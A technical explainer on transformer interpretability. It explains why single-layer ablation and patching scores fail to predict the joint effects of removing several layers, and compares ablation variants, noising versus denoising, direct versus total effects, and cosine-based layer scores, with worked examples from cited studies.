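# Single-layer scores and joint effects when several layers of a neural network are changed

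## Layers, the residual stream and the question of joint effects

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers, twelve in a small model and around a hundred in a large one. Each layer changes a set of numbers from which the network finally computes a prediction of the next word. To find out what one layer contributes, researchers often switch it off, run the network again and record how much the output changes. Engineers use this score to choose which layers to cut from a model that is too slow or too large. But the score only measures the effect of removing one layer while every other layer is intact. Removing several layers together can do great damage even if their scores are all near zero, and removing several layers with high scores can do less damage than the sum of their scores.

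*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI, on unfinished sentences. In one example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to somebody, so the right next word is "Mary". Each layer contains a sub-network called an MLP. Switching off any one MLP after the first made little difference to the answer. When all eleven were switched off together, the model on average scored "John" higher than "Mary".

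### From tokens to predictions

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The vector is a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Most later work describes what happens next in the terms of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, write the update as

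$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $f_\ell$ is everything that layer computes.

Each $f_\ell$ normally has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention part moves information from one token position to another. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and its output is the sum of their outputs. The MLP works on each position separately. In GPT-2, the MLP reads the stream after the attention part has added to it, while in Pythia, a family of research models, the two parts run in parallel.

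After the last layer, the network rescales the stream, a step called normalization, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding. This produces one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials to give probabilities for the next token.

The update equation is a simplification. Real layers normalize their input, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, though that step can be included in $f_\ell$. The final normalization falls outside $f_\ell$ and divides the whole stream by a measure of its size, so removing one layer's contribution changes the scale of all the others. Some recent designs replace the single stream with several parallel ones and learn how to mix them. Most interpretability methods assume one stream and do not transfer directly to these models,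 according to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026).

The addition in the equation makes it possible to skip a layer. If the network leaves out $f_\ell$, then $h_\ell$ equals $h_{\ell-1}$, and the next layer receives a vector of the right length with most of the usual content. In a plain stack, each layer's output replaces its input, so nothing carries the earlier content past the gap. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) recounts the finding that image networks survive the deletion of a layer only if they have such skip connections. It then repeats the test on a transformer and finds that only the first layer is crucial. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models without any retraining. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, except when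 they lost the first layer, which was catastrophic.

So the network still runs. It does not run as before, though, because every layer after the gap now receives a different input. A network of two layers is enough to see the consequence. Its final stream is

$$h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2\big(h_0 + f_1(h_0)\big).$$

The stream ends as $h_0 + f_2(h_0)$ without layer 1, as $h_0 + f_1(h_0)$ without layer 2, and as $h_0$ without either. The effect of each removal is the difference between the final stream with both layers and the stream after that removal. The two single effects add up to the joint effect only if $f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0)) = f_2(h_0)$, which means that layer 2 adds the same vector to the stream whether or not layer 1 ran.

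The sum of the changes from skipping each layer alone can be smaller or larger than the change from skipping both. Suppose layer 1 writes a vector $v$, and layer 2 writes $v$ only when it is missing from the stream. Skipping either layer alone then changes nothing, but skipping both loses $v$. Now suppose layer 1 writes $u$, and layer 2 writes $v$ only when $u is present. Skipping layer 1 loses both vectors, as does skipping both layers, and skipping layer 2 alone loses $v$. The sum of the single changes therefore counts $v$ twice.

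### Measuring the output

Researchers rarely compare streams directly. They reduce the output to one number, and the choice of number affects whether effects add.

The most common choice is the loss. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.00. The average over a text is the loss in nats per token.

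Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. The intact Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has a perplexity of 13.7 on the Wikipedia text that Su and colleagues used, which corresponds to a loss of 2.62 nats. Each measure can be calculated from the other, but effects that add up in loss generally don't add up in perplexity. For example, if a model has a perplexity of 10, removing either of two layers might double it to 20, and removing both might raise it to 40. The effects are then additive in loss, which rises by 0.69 nats for each layer alone and 1.39 for the pair. In perplexity, removing each layer alone adds 10, but removing both adds 30. A claim that removing two layers does more damage than the sum of their separate effects therefore needs to specify whether damage is measured in loss or perplexity.

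When a task has two candidate answers, the logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 on the sentences about Mary and John, and it gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", because softmax exponentiates both logits and divides the results by the same total, and $e^{3.56} \approx 35$.

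Logits also show changes that barely affect the loss. In an example from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% requires increasing its logit by 9.22 if the other logits stay fixed, but its log probability rises by only 0.01 nats. A layer that makes a confident model even more confident can therefore seem to have little effect when measured by the loss.

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model ranks the right answer first. (In Lad and colleagues' experiments, it instead means agreement with the unaltered model's first choice, which may be wrong.) Accuracy is the easiest measure to understand but the most misleading for joint effects, because it counts every case as either right or wrong. For example, a prompt might have a logit difference of 3.56, with three layers that each contribute 1.5 to it. Removing any one leaves 2.06, and removing any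 two leaves 0.56, so the answer stays right. Removing all three gives −0.94 and a wrong answer. The effects add exactly in logits, but accuracy changes only when all three layers are removed.

Something close to this happens in real models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports an experiment on 21 attention heads in Qwen-VL 7B, a model that takes images as well as text. These heads promote an answer from the model's prior knowledge over what the image shows. Of the answers that flipped when all 21 heads were turned off, 85.5% did not flip when any single head was turned off. Removing a single head still lowered the logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so each head contributed to the effect even when the answer did not flip. The pattern was weaker in a second model, PaliGemma 3B, where the figure corresponding to 85.5% was 35.3% and one head alone accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

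Measures can also disagree about which layers matter at all, because a layer's score always depends on the output being measured and the text used. Su and colleagues removed 8 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B in several ways, each time fitting a linear map to replace them. One choice of layers gave a perplexity of 22.6 and a score of 27.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing yields 25%. Another choice gave a worse perplexity, 39.4, but scored 67.1% on MMLU, almost as good as the intact model's 68.4%.

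### Joint damage and the additive prediction

Let $S$ be a set of layers, and let $c(S)$ be the damage from altering all of them in one run. With loss as the measure, $c(S)$ is the loss of the altered model minus the loss of the intact one. With logit difference it is the drop, so that a larger $c$ again means more harm. Altering nothing does no damage, hence $c(\emptyset) = 0$. A single-layer score is $c(\{i\})$ for one layer $i$, and the additive prediction for a set is the sum of its members' scores:

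$$\sum_{i \in S} c(\{i\}).$$

If changing layer 10 or layer 11 alone degrades performance by 0.1 nats, the additive prediction for changing both is 0.2. A joint effect of 0.5 would be super-additive, larger than the sum, and a joint effect of 0.12 would be sub-additive. Changing the eleven MLPs in GPT-2 small together lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, a joint $c$ of about 4.7, although changing each one alone has little effect.

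There is no general reason to expect the prediction to hold. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) treats the damage from several removals as non-additive because removing one layer changes the inputs of the layers after it. Su and colleagues measured the gap by evaluating about 53,000 shortened versions of four models. They mostly treated two adjacent layers as one group and removed every possible combination of a few groups. In Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, the average gap between $c(S)$ and the additive prediction was 21% of the average damage with two groups removed and 50% with six. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap grew from 7% to 25%. These averages ignore direction, so they mix sets that did more damage than predicted with sets that did less. Adding up single-layer scores is a fair approximation for light pruning of the larger model, but it gets worse as more layers are removed.

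Expressing the gap between a joint effect and the sum of the single effects as a percentage of that sum can mislead when the sum is small. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) reports joint and single effects for attention heads and selected MLP neurons in several medical language models. Its largest super-additive ratio, 68% above the sum, comes from an excess of 0.122 over a predicted effect of only 0.180, and the paper rightly does not interpret it. The clearest departure from additivity in that work was sub-additive. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 1.8 below the sum, or about 24%, in a single measurement without replication. The problem with percentages is worst when the single-layer scores are all near zero, which is the case that raises the question of joint effects. The sum is then also near zero, and almost any joint effect will be a huge multiple of it. The absolute difference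 between the joint effect and the sum is safer to report.

We need to know when $c(S)$, the score for changing all the layers in $S$ together, differs from the sum of their single-layer scores, and what we can conclude about each layer when it does. The second question is harder. If two layers each score 0 when changed alone but 0.5 nats when changed together, the 0.5 nats is a joint effect of the pair, and these scores alone do not determine how to divide it between the layers.

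### Heads, MLPs and whole layers

In the definition of $c(S)$, the set $S$ can contain heads, MLPs or single neurons instead of layers, since all of them add their output to the same stream. Heads and MLPs are the usual units in research on circuits, the sparse sub-networks behind particular behaviors (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). Much of the best evidence on joint effects therefore concerns heads. A head is small enough that researchers can often say what it does and then check whether another head does the same thing.

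*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives a typical example of components whose effects overlap. Induction heads attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Ablating a component means replacing its output with an uninformative value or skipping it. The experiment ablated five induction heads, then the rest of the larger group they belonged to, then the whole group. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the effects of ablating the two parts separately added up to well over the effect of ablating the whole group.

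Such results about heads may not apply to layers, for several reasons. One is that "layer" has different meanings. Elhage and colleagues use it for an attention part or an MLP part, and call the two together a "residual block", whereas in the pruning literature a layer is the whole block. An experiment on "attention layer 18" therefore leaves that block's MLP in place.

Whether the effects of two changes add up also depends on where the changed components sit in the network. Two attention heads in the same layer read the same input, so neither can change the other's output. If their effects don't add up, the cause must lie later, in the layer's MLP, in the following layers or in the final normalization. Two whole layers always run in sequence, so the earlier one can directly change the output of the later one.

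A third difference is that deleting a layer may also delete the substitutes for its own heads. Wang and colleagues found three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10 (counting from 0). They also found eight backup heads that take on this role only after the first three are ablated. Six of the eight are in the same two layers. Ablating the three main heads leaves the backups in place, while skipping layers 9 and 10 removes those six as well, so the two experiments could give very different results for the same three heads.

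Head experiments also tend to measure a logit difference on one narrow kind of sentence, while layer experiments tend to measure average loss on general text. A head that is decisive for choosing between two names may have little effect on that average loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, narrowed this gap by ablating single heads on general text, and found that later components still offset part of the damage.

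It is less clear whether the same compensation explains the behavior of whole layers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) gives some evidence for it at an intermediate size. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated entire attention parts in a model with 7 billion parameters and saw a later attention part increase its contribution. They also found that a part's direct contribution to the answer poorly predicted the damage from removing it. Many single heads showed the same poor match, although Rushing and Nanda had suspected that ablating entire attention parts was too drastic and that smaller ablations would give cleaner results. The size of the ablation therefore does not fully explain the mismatch.

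However, Su and colleagues tested compensation directly for complete layers, and the result was negative. Excluding the few layers whose removal wrecks the model, they found that removing two nearby layers usually does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. If this happened because later layers compensate for single removals, the excess damage should be largest where those layers restore most of what is missing. The rank correlation between the excess and the amount restored was only 0.17, against 0.72 between the excess and the distance between the removed layers. One layer in such a pair may still stand in for the other, but the backup heads in GPT-2 small are not evidence that it does.

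## How ablation and patching score a single layer

A single-layer score $c(\{i\})$ is the damage from altering only layer $i$. Researchers alter layers in several ways, and the same layer can score high under one method and near zero under another. The methods differ in which vector they substitute, whether later layers' outputs can change in response, and whether they replace only this layer's output or the entire residual stream at that point. Much of the evidence again comes from heads and MLPs, but the same operations apply to whole layers.

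### What replaces the layer's output

Let $m = f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$ be the vector that layer $\ell$ adds to the stream on a given text. Ablation replaces $m$ with a vector $r$ that carries little or no information about the text, and the later layers then run as usual.

Zero ablation sets $r = 0$, which for a whole layer is the same as skipping it. The score shows how the network performs when the layer adds nothing. But zero may be a very unusual output for the layer. If a layer adds nearly the same large vector on every text, the later layers have adapted to that vector during training, and zero ablation removes it along with whatever the layer computed about the particular text.

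Mean ablation sets $r$ to the average of $m$ over a set of texts. This keeps the constant part of the layer's output and removes the variation, so the score measures how much the network depends on variation in that output across texts. The score also depends on which texts are averaged. For example, an average over sentences that all mention two people still encodes that there are two people, so a layer that supplies only this fact would get a score near zero.

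Resample ablation sets $r$ to the layer's output on another text, chosen at random. The later layers receive a real output of the layer, but it carries information about the wrong text. The score therefore combines the loss of the right information with the effect of misleading information.

The same layer can get very different scores from zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling. Suppose a layer writes the number 6 on half of all texts and 4 on the other half, and later layers subtract 5 to recover a signal of +1 or −1. The score is the average squared error in that signal. Zero ablation turns the signal into −5, so the squared error is 36 when the signal should be +1 and 16 when it should be −1, for a score of 26. Mean ablation writes 5, which makes the signal 0 and the score 1. Resampling writes the right number half of the time and otherwise causes a squared error of 4, for a score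 of 2.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the damage from losing information about the text. Spoofing is the damage from the replacement itself, which can make later layers process the text as if it were a different one, or put them in a state that no training text produced. In the example, deletion accounts for a damage of 1 under zero ablation, and spoofing accounts for the other 25.

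To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$r^* = \arg\min_r \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_r(x),\, M(x))\big].$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction on text $x$, $M_r(x)$ is its prediction with the layer's output fixed at $r$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance between the two predictions. Because $r^*$ has no closed formula, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

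No replacement chosen independently of the text can do less damage than $r^*$. By definition, no other constant does less. A random replacement, as in resampling, does the average damage of the constants it draws from, which cannot be lower than the damage from $r^*$. In the example above, $r^*$ is the mean, 5. In a real network the later layers are nonlinear, so $r^*$ usually differs from the mean.

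The choice of ablation method greatly affects the score. Li and Janson scored the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. They attribute the extra damage from the other methods entirely to spoofing.

They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names. This replacement fits the rest of the sentence, so it disturbs the later layers less. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation. Zero and mean ablation therefore give different rankings of the components as well as different scores.

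Zero ablation and mean ablation can give similar scores. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated random sets of neurons inside the attention heads of the language model Mistral 7B. The intact model predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. With half of these neurons ablated, its accuracy was 48.0% under zero ablation and 49.7% under mean ablation. Most of the neurons have an average near zero, so the two replacements were almost the same. Accuracy under resampling was only 18 to 27%, though the replacements came from random characters, random tokens and machine-written text rather than ordinary sentences. Before trusting a zero-ablation score, one can therefore check how far the layer's average output is from zero.

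In optimal ablation, the best constants for two layers ablated together may differ from the best constants for each layer alone. Refitting the constants for the pair can only reduce the joint damage, so a joint effect smaller than the sum of the two single-layer effects may partly reflect the refitting.

A researcher can also ablate by editing weights. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyzes a component that computes a vector $z(x)$ and writes $Wz(x)$ to the stream. Projecting a unit direction $u$ out of $W$ gives

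$$W z(x) - W(I - uu^\top)z(x) = (Wu)\,\langle u, z(x)\rangle,$$

so the edit deletes exactly one term from what the component writes. Khemais proves that the edited network then has the same values at every later point as an unedited network in which the experimenter changes the component's output during the run. For one component, then, a weight edit is just an ablation in another form. The practical difference is that the edit affects every token position of every text, while an intervention during the run can target a single position.

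### Patching in two directions

Activation patching replaces a layer's output with the same layer's output on a second text, which the researcher chooses for comparison. Usually one text is clean, such as the sentence whose answer is "Mary", and the other is a corrupted text that differs from it in a controlled way.

Noising runs the model on the clean text but replaces the layer's output with its output from the corrupted text. A large drop in performance shows that performance depends on the layer's clean output even when everything else is intact. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted text and inserts the layer's clean output. A large rise in performance shows that this output can restore the answer even when the rest of the run starts from the corrupted text.

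These look like two measurements of the same thing, but Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that they are not. Let $x$ be the clean text, $x'$ the corrupted text, $M(x)$ and $M(x')$ the layer's output on each, and $Y$ the output measure, such as a logit difference. The proof compares four runs:

| | Layer's output from the clean text | Layer's output from the corrupted text |
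|---|---|---|
| Rest of the run on the clean text | $Y(x)$ | $Y(x, M(x'))$ |
| Rest of the run on the corrupted text | $Y(x', M(x))$ | $Y(x')$ |

In all four runs, the later layers compute their outputs from whatever reaches them. Denoising compares the two runs in the bottom row, which gives the pure indirect effect:

$$\text{PIE} = Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x').$$

Noising compares the two runs in the top row, which gives the natural indirect effect:

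$$\text{NIE} = Y(x) - Y(x, M(x')).$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of all four runs:

$$\text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y(x) - Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x', M(x)) + Y(x') = \text{INT}.$$

Noising therefore measures PIE + INT, and denoising measures PIE alone. INT is the interaction between the layer and its bypass, which is everything that reaches the later layers without passing through it. For a whole layer the bypass is the skip connection, and for a head it also includes the other heads in the same layer. The derivation is plain arithmetic on four numbers, so it holds for components of any size. (Some papers follow an older convention and use "natural indirect effect" for what is PIE here.)

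The full difference between the clean and corrupted runs has a third part, the pure direct effect. It is the gain from running the model on the clean text while holding the layer's output at its corrupted value, $\text{PDE} = Y(x, M(x')) - Y(x')$. The three parts sum to the full difference, $Y(x) - Y(x') = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT}$.

Two extreme cases illustrate INT. In the first, the output is 1 when both the layer and the bypass carry clean information, and 0 otherwise. Noising gives 1 and denoising gives 0, so INT is 1, and a researcher who used only denoising would miss the layer. In the second, clean information from either one is enough for an output of 1. Noising gives 0 and denoising gives 1, so INT is −1, and a researcher who used only noising would miss the layer.

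Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both scores for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each corrupted sentence used the same template as the clean one, but with new names and no name repeated. One of the three name-copying heads is head 9 in layer 9 (L9H9). Inserting its clean output into the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head. Its interaction was −2.281, so its noising score was only 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294, which ranked 12th. L9H9 contributes much less when the rest of the network also runs on the clean sentence.

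| Head | Role | Denoising (PIE) | INT | Noising (NIE) | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies the right name | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | copies the right name | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L5H5 | induction head | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L8H6 | steers the copying heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |

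L9H6 appears to help the answer under denoising but to harm it under noising. L5H5 and L8H6 have almost no effect under denoising but two of the largest effects under noising, because they help only when other heads also run on the clean sentence. These scores are averages over sentence pairs, and for 22 of the 26 heads in the known circuit for this task, the standard deviation of the denoising score was larger than the absolute value of its mean.

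How closely the two scores agree depends on how different the two texts are. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the scores across all heads was 0.996 on a subject-verb agreement task, where the texts differ by one word. On the Mary and John task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted sentence swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used new names without repetition. The correlation was even lower in larger models, at 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on the Mary and John task with new names and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on a task about which of two years is later. The interaction is small when the two texts produce similar activations, or when the later layers respond almost linearly to the change.

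A corrupted text very close to the clean one can hide components. When the corrupted sentence only swaps the names, it still contains a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition do much the same thing on both sentences. With this corruption, none of the four induction heads in the circuit ranks in the top 26 by noising, although one of them, L5H5, ranks second with the other corruption. Good agreement between the two directions therefore does not prove that a patching experiment has found all the important layers.

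### A contrast between texts and an absolute level

Patching and ablation can also disagree when there is no interaction at all. Khemais shows this in a model whose components simply add up. Component $i$ contributes $q_i(x)$ to a score on text $x$, and the sign of the total score determines the answer. Patching component $i$ from text $A$ into a run on text $B$ changes the score by

$$q_i(A) - q_i(B),$$

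which is a contrast between two texts. Zero ablation on text $B$ changes it by $-q_i(B)$, which depends on the absolute level of the contribution on that text alone. Neither quantity limits the size of the other.

If two components each contribute +1 on text $A$ and −½ on text $B$, the total is 2 on $A$ and −1 on $B$. Patching either component from $A$ into $B$ gives 1 − ½ = ½, which flips the answer. Ablating either one on $B$ gives −½, which leaves the answer unchanged. Conversely, patching can't detect a layer that does the same essential work on both texts. If the layer contributes 5 on both, patching it changes nothing, but ablating it lowers the score by 5.

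Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, compared ablation and patching in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained language model. For each of five pairs of sentences, a search found six heads or MLPs whose patched outputs at least partly restored the answer. The effects of patching and zeroing these components differed by 0.224 to 0.852, where 1 is full recovery. The theory does not predict the size of this gap, so the result confirms only that the two operations had different effects on all five pairs.

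Ablation and patching can have their largest effects in different layers. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) scores the attention heads of TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, layer by layer. Among the heads numbered 2, ablation had its largest effect in layer 0 and patching had its largest effect in layer 6. The ablation effect in layer 0 was small, at 0.076 standard deviations, and on a second dataset the largest ablation effect was in layer 16. These results therefore don't reliably identify either layer 0 or layer 6 as the one where head 2 matters most.

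Restoring an ablated component's output on the same prompt is weaker evidence of what the component carries than patching that output into a different prompt. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes heads whose removal harms the model's answer. Restoring their clean outputs on the same prompt repaired the harm, but patching those outputs into a matched prompt that called for a different computation did not make the model switch to the original one. The repair shows that the ablation caused the damage, but not what information the heads carry.

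Wrong information can also disrupt a network more than missing information. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compares inserting a component's output from another text with deleting the component's output. For some components, insertion was substantially more disruptive, and the same component could behave differently on the Mary and John task. A component can therefore have a large patching score and a small ablation score on one task, and neither score necessarily holds for another task.

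### Direct and total effects

The interventions so far allow the outputs of later layers to change, so they measure a total effect. This total includes the effect of the altered layer's own output and of every change it causes in later layers. A direct effect excludes those later changes. To measure it, a researcher alters one layer, holds every later layer's output at its value from the intact run, and records how the final prediction changes.

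In a network with two layers, removing layer 1 takes the following amount away from the final stream:

$$f_1(h_0) + \big[f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0)) - f_2(h_0)\big].$$

The first term is the direct effect and the bracket is the change in layer 2. If layer 2 fully compensates for the missing output of layer 1, removing layer 1 has a direct effect but no total effect. If layer 2 instead depends on layer 1's output to write its own, the direct effect is the loss of layer 1's vector, while the total effect also includes the loss of layer 2's. The total effect can therefore be smaller or larger than the direct effect. The two are the same for the last layer, because there is no later layer whose output could change.

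Recomputation also happens inside a layer. In most models the MLP runs after attention, so removing an attention head changes the output of the MLP in the same layer, while removing only the MLP leaves that layer's attention output unchanged. Skipping the whole layer removes both, and only later layers can change in response.

Total effects tend to be larger for early layers because later layers depend on their output. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, trained transformers with two separate stacks of layers. One stack stored the context, and the other predicted the next token by reading the stored states. In one model with twelve layers in each stack, zeroing a context layer's output did the most damage in early layers. Kim then left all the layers running and restricted which context layers the prediction stack could read. Restricting it to early layers did 2.5 to 5.4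 times as much damage as restricting it to late ones. The prediction stack relied mainly on the late context layers, and the early ones had high ablation scores because every later context layer built on them.

An experimenter can also hold just one later component fixed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, call this clamping and use it to explain a blind spot of single patches. Suppose head A feeds head B, and describe their outputs by two numbers, $a$ and $b$. Patching A lets B recompute, so that $b$ takes some value $e(a)$. Patching B leaves A at its clean value $a_0$. These experiments only reach states in which either $b = e(a)$ or $a = a_0$. If the output contains a term such as

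$$(a - a_0)(b - e(a)),$$

that term is zero in every one of these states. No collection of single patches can then reveal it.

To look for such a term, the experimenter has to change A, then compare the output when B is held at its clean value with the output when B is set to another value. Kadu and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small for heads such as L8H6, which feed the heads that copy the name. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the effect of the later head by only 2.62% of its typical size. The earlier head evidently works by changing what the later head writes, and hardly changes how much a given output from that head affects the model's output. Kadu and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

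### How much earlier work a patch brings with it

Patching experiments differ in another respect that the word "layer" easily hides. Some replace the vector that layer $\ell$ wrote, and some overwrite the whole residual stream after layer $\ell$. The stream at that point is a sum,

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} f_k(h_{k-1}).$$

Replacing the layer's output changes only the last term. Overwriting the stream replaces the initial token vector and the output of every layer up to $\ell$.

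In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026), the experimenters ran the model on one addition problem and saved the stream after layer $\ell$. They then ran it on a second problem, overwrote the stream with the saved values and let the remaining layers run normally. The patch succeeded if the model gave the first problem's answer. They overwrote only the last token position in one version and all the positions before it in another.

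Overwriting every position would have made the patch succeed at any depth, even after a layer that does nothing, because the later layers would have received exactly what they receive on the first problem and produced the same answer. Overwriting one position is more informative because it shows by what depth that position holds the information that determines the answer, though not which layer put it there.

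Results at successive layers therefore do not measure separate contributions. Suppose layer 10 of a model with layers 0 to 31 moves the answer to the last position, and no later layer changes it. Overwriting that position succeeds after layer 10 and after each of the 21 layers that follow. All 22 patches reflect layer 10's contribution, so adding up their scores would count it 22 times.

The increase in score from one layer to the next can also miss a layer's contribution. If layer 9 writes information at the last position from which layer 10 can compute the answer, overwriting the stream after layer 9 already succeeds. The score then does not rise at layer 10, even though the answer depends on layer 10's computation. To measure layer 10's contribution, the experimenter has to alter that layer's own output.

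In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) patched both the whole stream and the outputs of single components at the same depth in Qwen3.6-27B. The model had to recognize the language of a passage and use that information to answer a question. Mazaheri replaced activations at the question's position with activations from a passage in another language, then measured how high the new language's name ranked among all words that could be read from the stream a few layers later. Overwriting the stream at layer 39 raised the score by 1.908, where 1 is a tenfold improvement in rank. Replacing only that layer's attention output raised it by 1.618, and replacing only its MLP output lowered it by 0.400.

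The effects of the layer's two parts add up to 1.218, well short of the stream's 1.908. The stream also carries the output of earlier layers. In addition, the effects of separate patches need not add up, so Mazaheri does not conclude that the attention output is responsible for 85% of the stream's effect, even though patching it produces an effect that large. The difference between the attention and stream patches almost disappears on a percentile scale, where they scored 0.0135 and 0.0137, because percentiles barely separate ranks near the top of a large vocabulary.

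The score also depends on the layer at which the researcher reads the result. If this is always a late layer, information patched into an early layer passes through many more layers before it is read than information patched into a late one. A low score for an early layer may then mean that later layers overwrote the information, rather than that the early layer could not hold it. Mazaheri at first confused these two explanations and found a false starting point for the effect. Reading every patch three to five layers after the insertion removed the problem.

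An experimenter can also copy a component's weights from one model into another without bringing over the computation in earlier layers. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a base model with a version trained to follow instructions. They copied the weights of one head or MLP neuron from the trained version into the base model, kept the input the same and measured how much of an internal signal for instruction-following this restored. They also did the experiment with activations, copying a component's output instead of its weights.

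Copying a component's output and copying its weights can give different results, because the component may only pass on a signal from earlier layers. Its output in the trained version contains that signal, so copying the output brings the signal into the base model. Copying only the weights has little effect, because the base model's earlier layers don't produce the signal. Sun and colleagues found the strongest candidates for the source of the signal in shallow layers, while heads in the middle layers mostly collected and routed it. A high activation-patching score for a middle layer is therefore weak evidence that training stored the ability there.

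### Comparing a layer's input and output

Some researchers avoid interventions and measure how much a layer changes the stream. They use cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, and score the layer as

$$1 - \frac{h_{\ell-1} \cdot h_\ell}{\lVert h_{\ell-1} \rVert \, \lVert h_\ell \rVert},$$

averaged over tokens and texts. A layer that leaves the direction of the stream unchanged scores 0. The method is cheap, since one run of the intact model gives the scores for all layers, and it is popular for deciding which layers to cut.

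But a small change to the stream can have a large total effect. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that removing the lowest-scoring layer can take a transformer from right on every text in a dataset to wrong on every one, however close to zero that layer's score is. In their construction, the layer makes a tiny change that later layers amplify. Other layers score higher because they make large changes, but in directions that do not affect the answer.

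In the trained language model OLMo, layer 16 has a low cosine score, but removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets. Hinostroza and colleagues compared the cosine scores of the middle 28 layers with the change in accuracy after each removal. If the score predicted the change perfectly, the correlation would be −1. They found correlations of −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo.

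The cosine score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This figure overstates the problem because it includes layers that are off by only one place. A random order of 28 layers would be wrong only slightly more often, about 96% of the time. When Hinostroza and colleagues counted only substantial errors, these still made up 53.6% of cases.

They recommend removing each layer in turn and measuring the accuracy that remains. If $A$ is the intact model's accuracy, $A_{-\ell}$ its accuracy without layer $\ell$, and $g$ the accuracy of guessing, with $A > g$, the score is

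$$1 - \frac{\max(A_{-\ell} - g,\; 0)}{A - g}.$$

If removing a layer lowers accuracy from 75% to 50% on a test where guessing gives 25%, the layer scores 0.5, because the model has lost half of its accuracy above chance. The score is negative when removing the layer raises accuracy. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on a mathematics dataset and lowered it by about 6% on a programming dataset.

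This score is better suited to pruning for a known task. Hinostroza and colleagues used it to rank the layers of LLaMA-3-8B for removal. With 22% of the layers removed, the model still had more than 75% accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. But the score's upper limit of 1 distorts joint effects. If removing either of two layers reduces the model to chance accuracy, each layer scores 1, and so does the pair. The joint effect is then half the sum of the single effects, regardless of what the two layers do.

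## What a null result for one layer shows

Researchers often report that altering one layer alone had no significant effect. They may mean that the output did not change significantly, or that it did not change significantly more than under a random alteration of the same size at the same point. The second can be true even when altering the layer clearly changes the output. Neither result shows that altering a group of such layers together has no effect.

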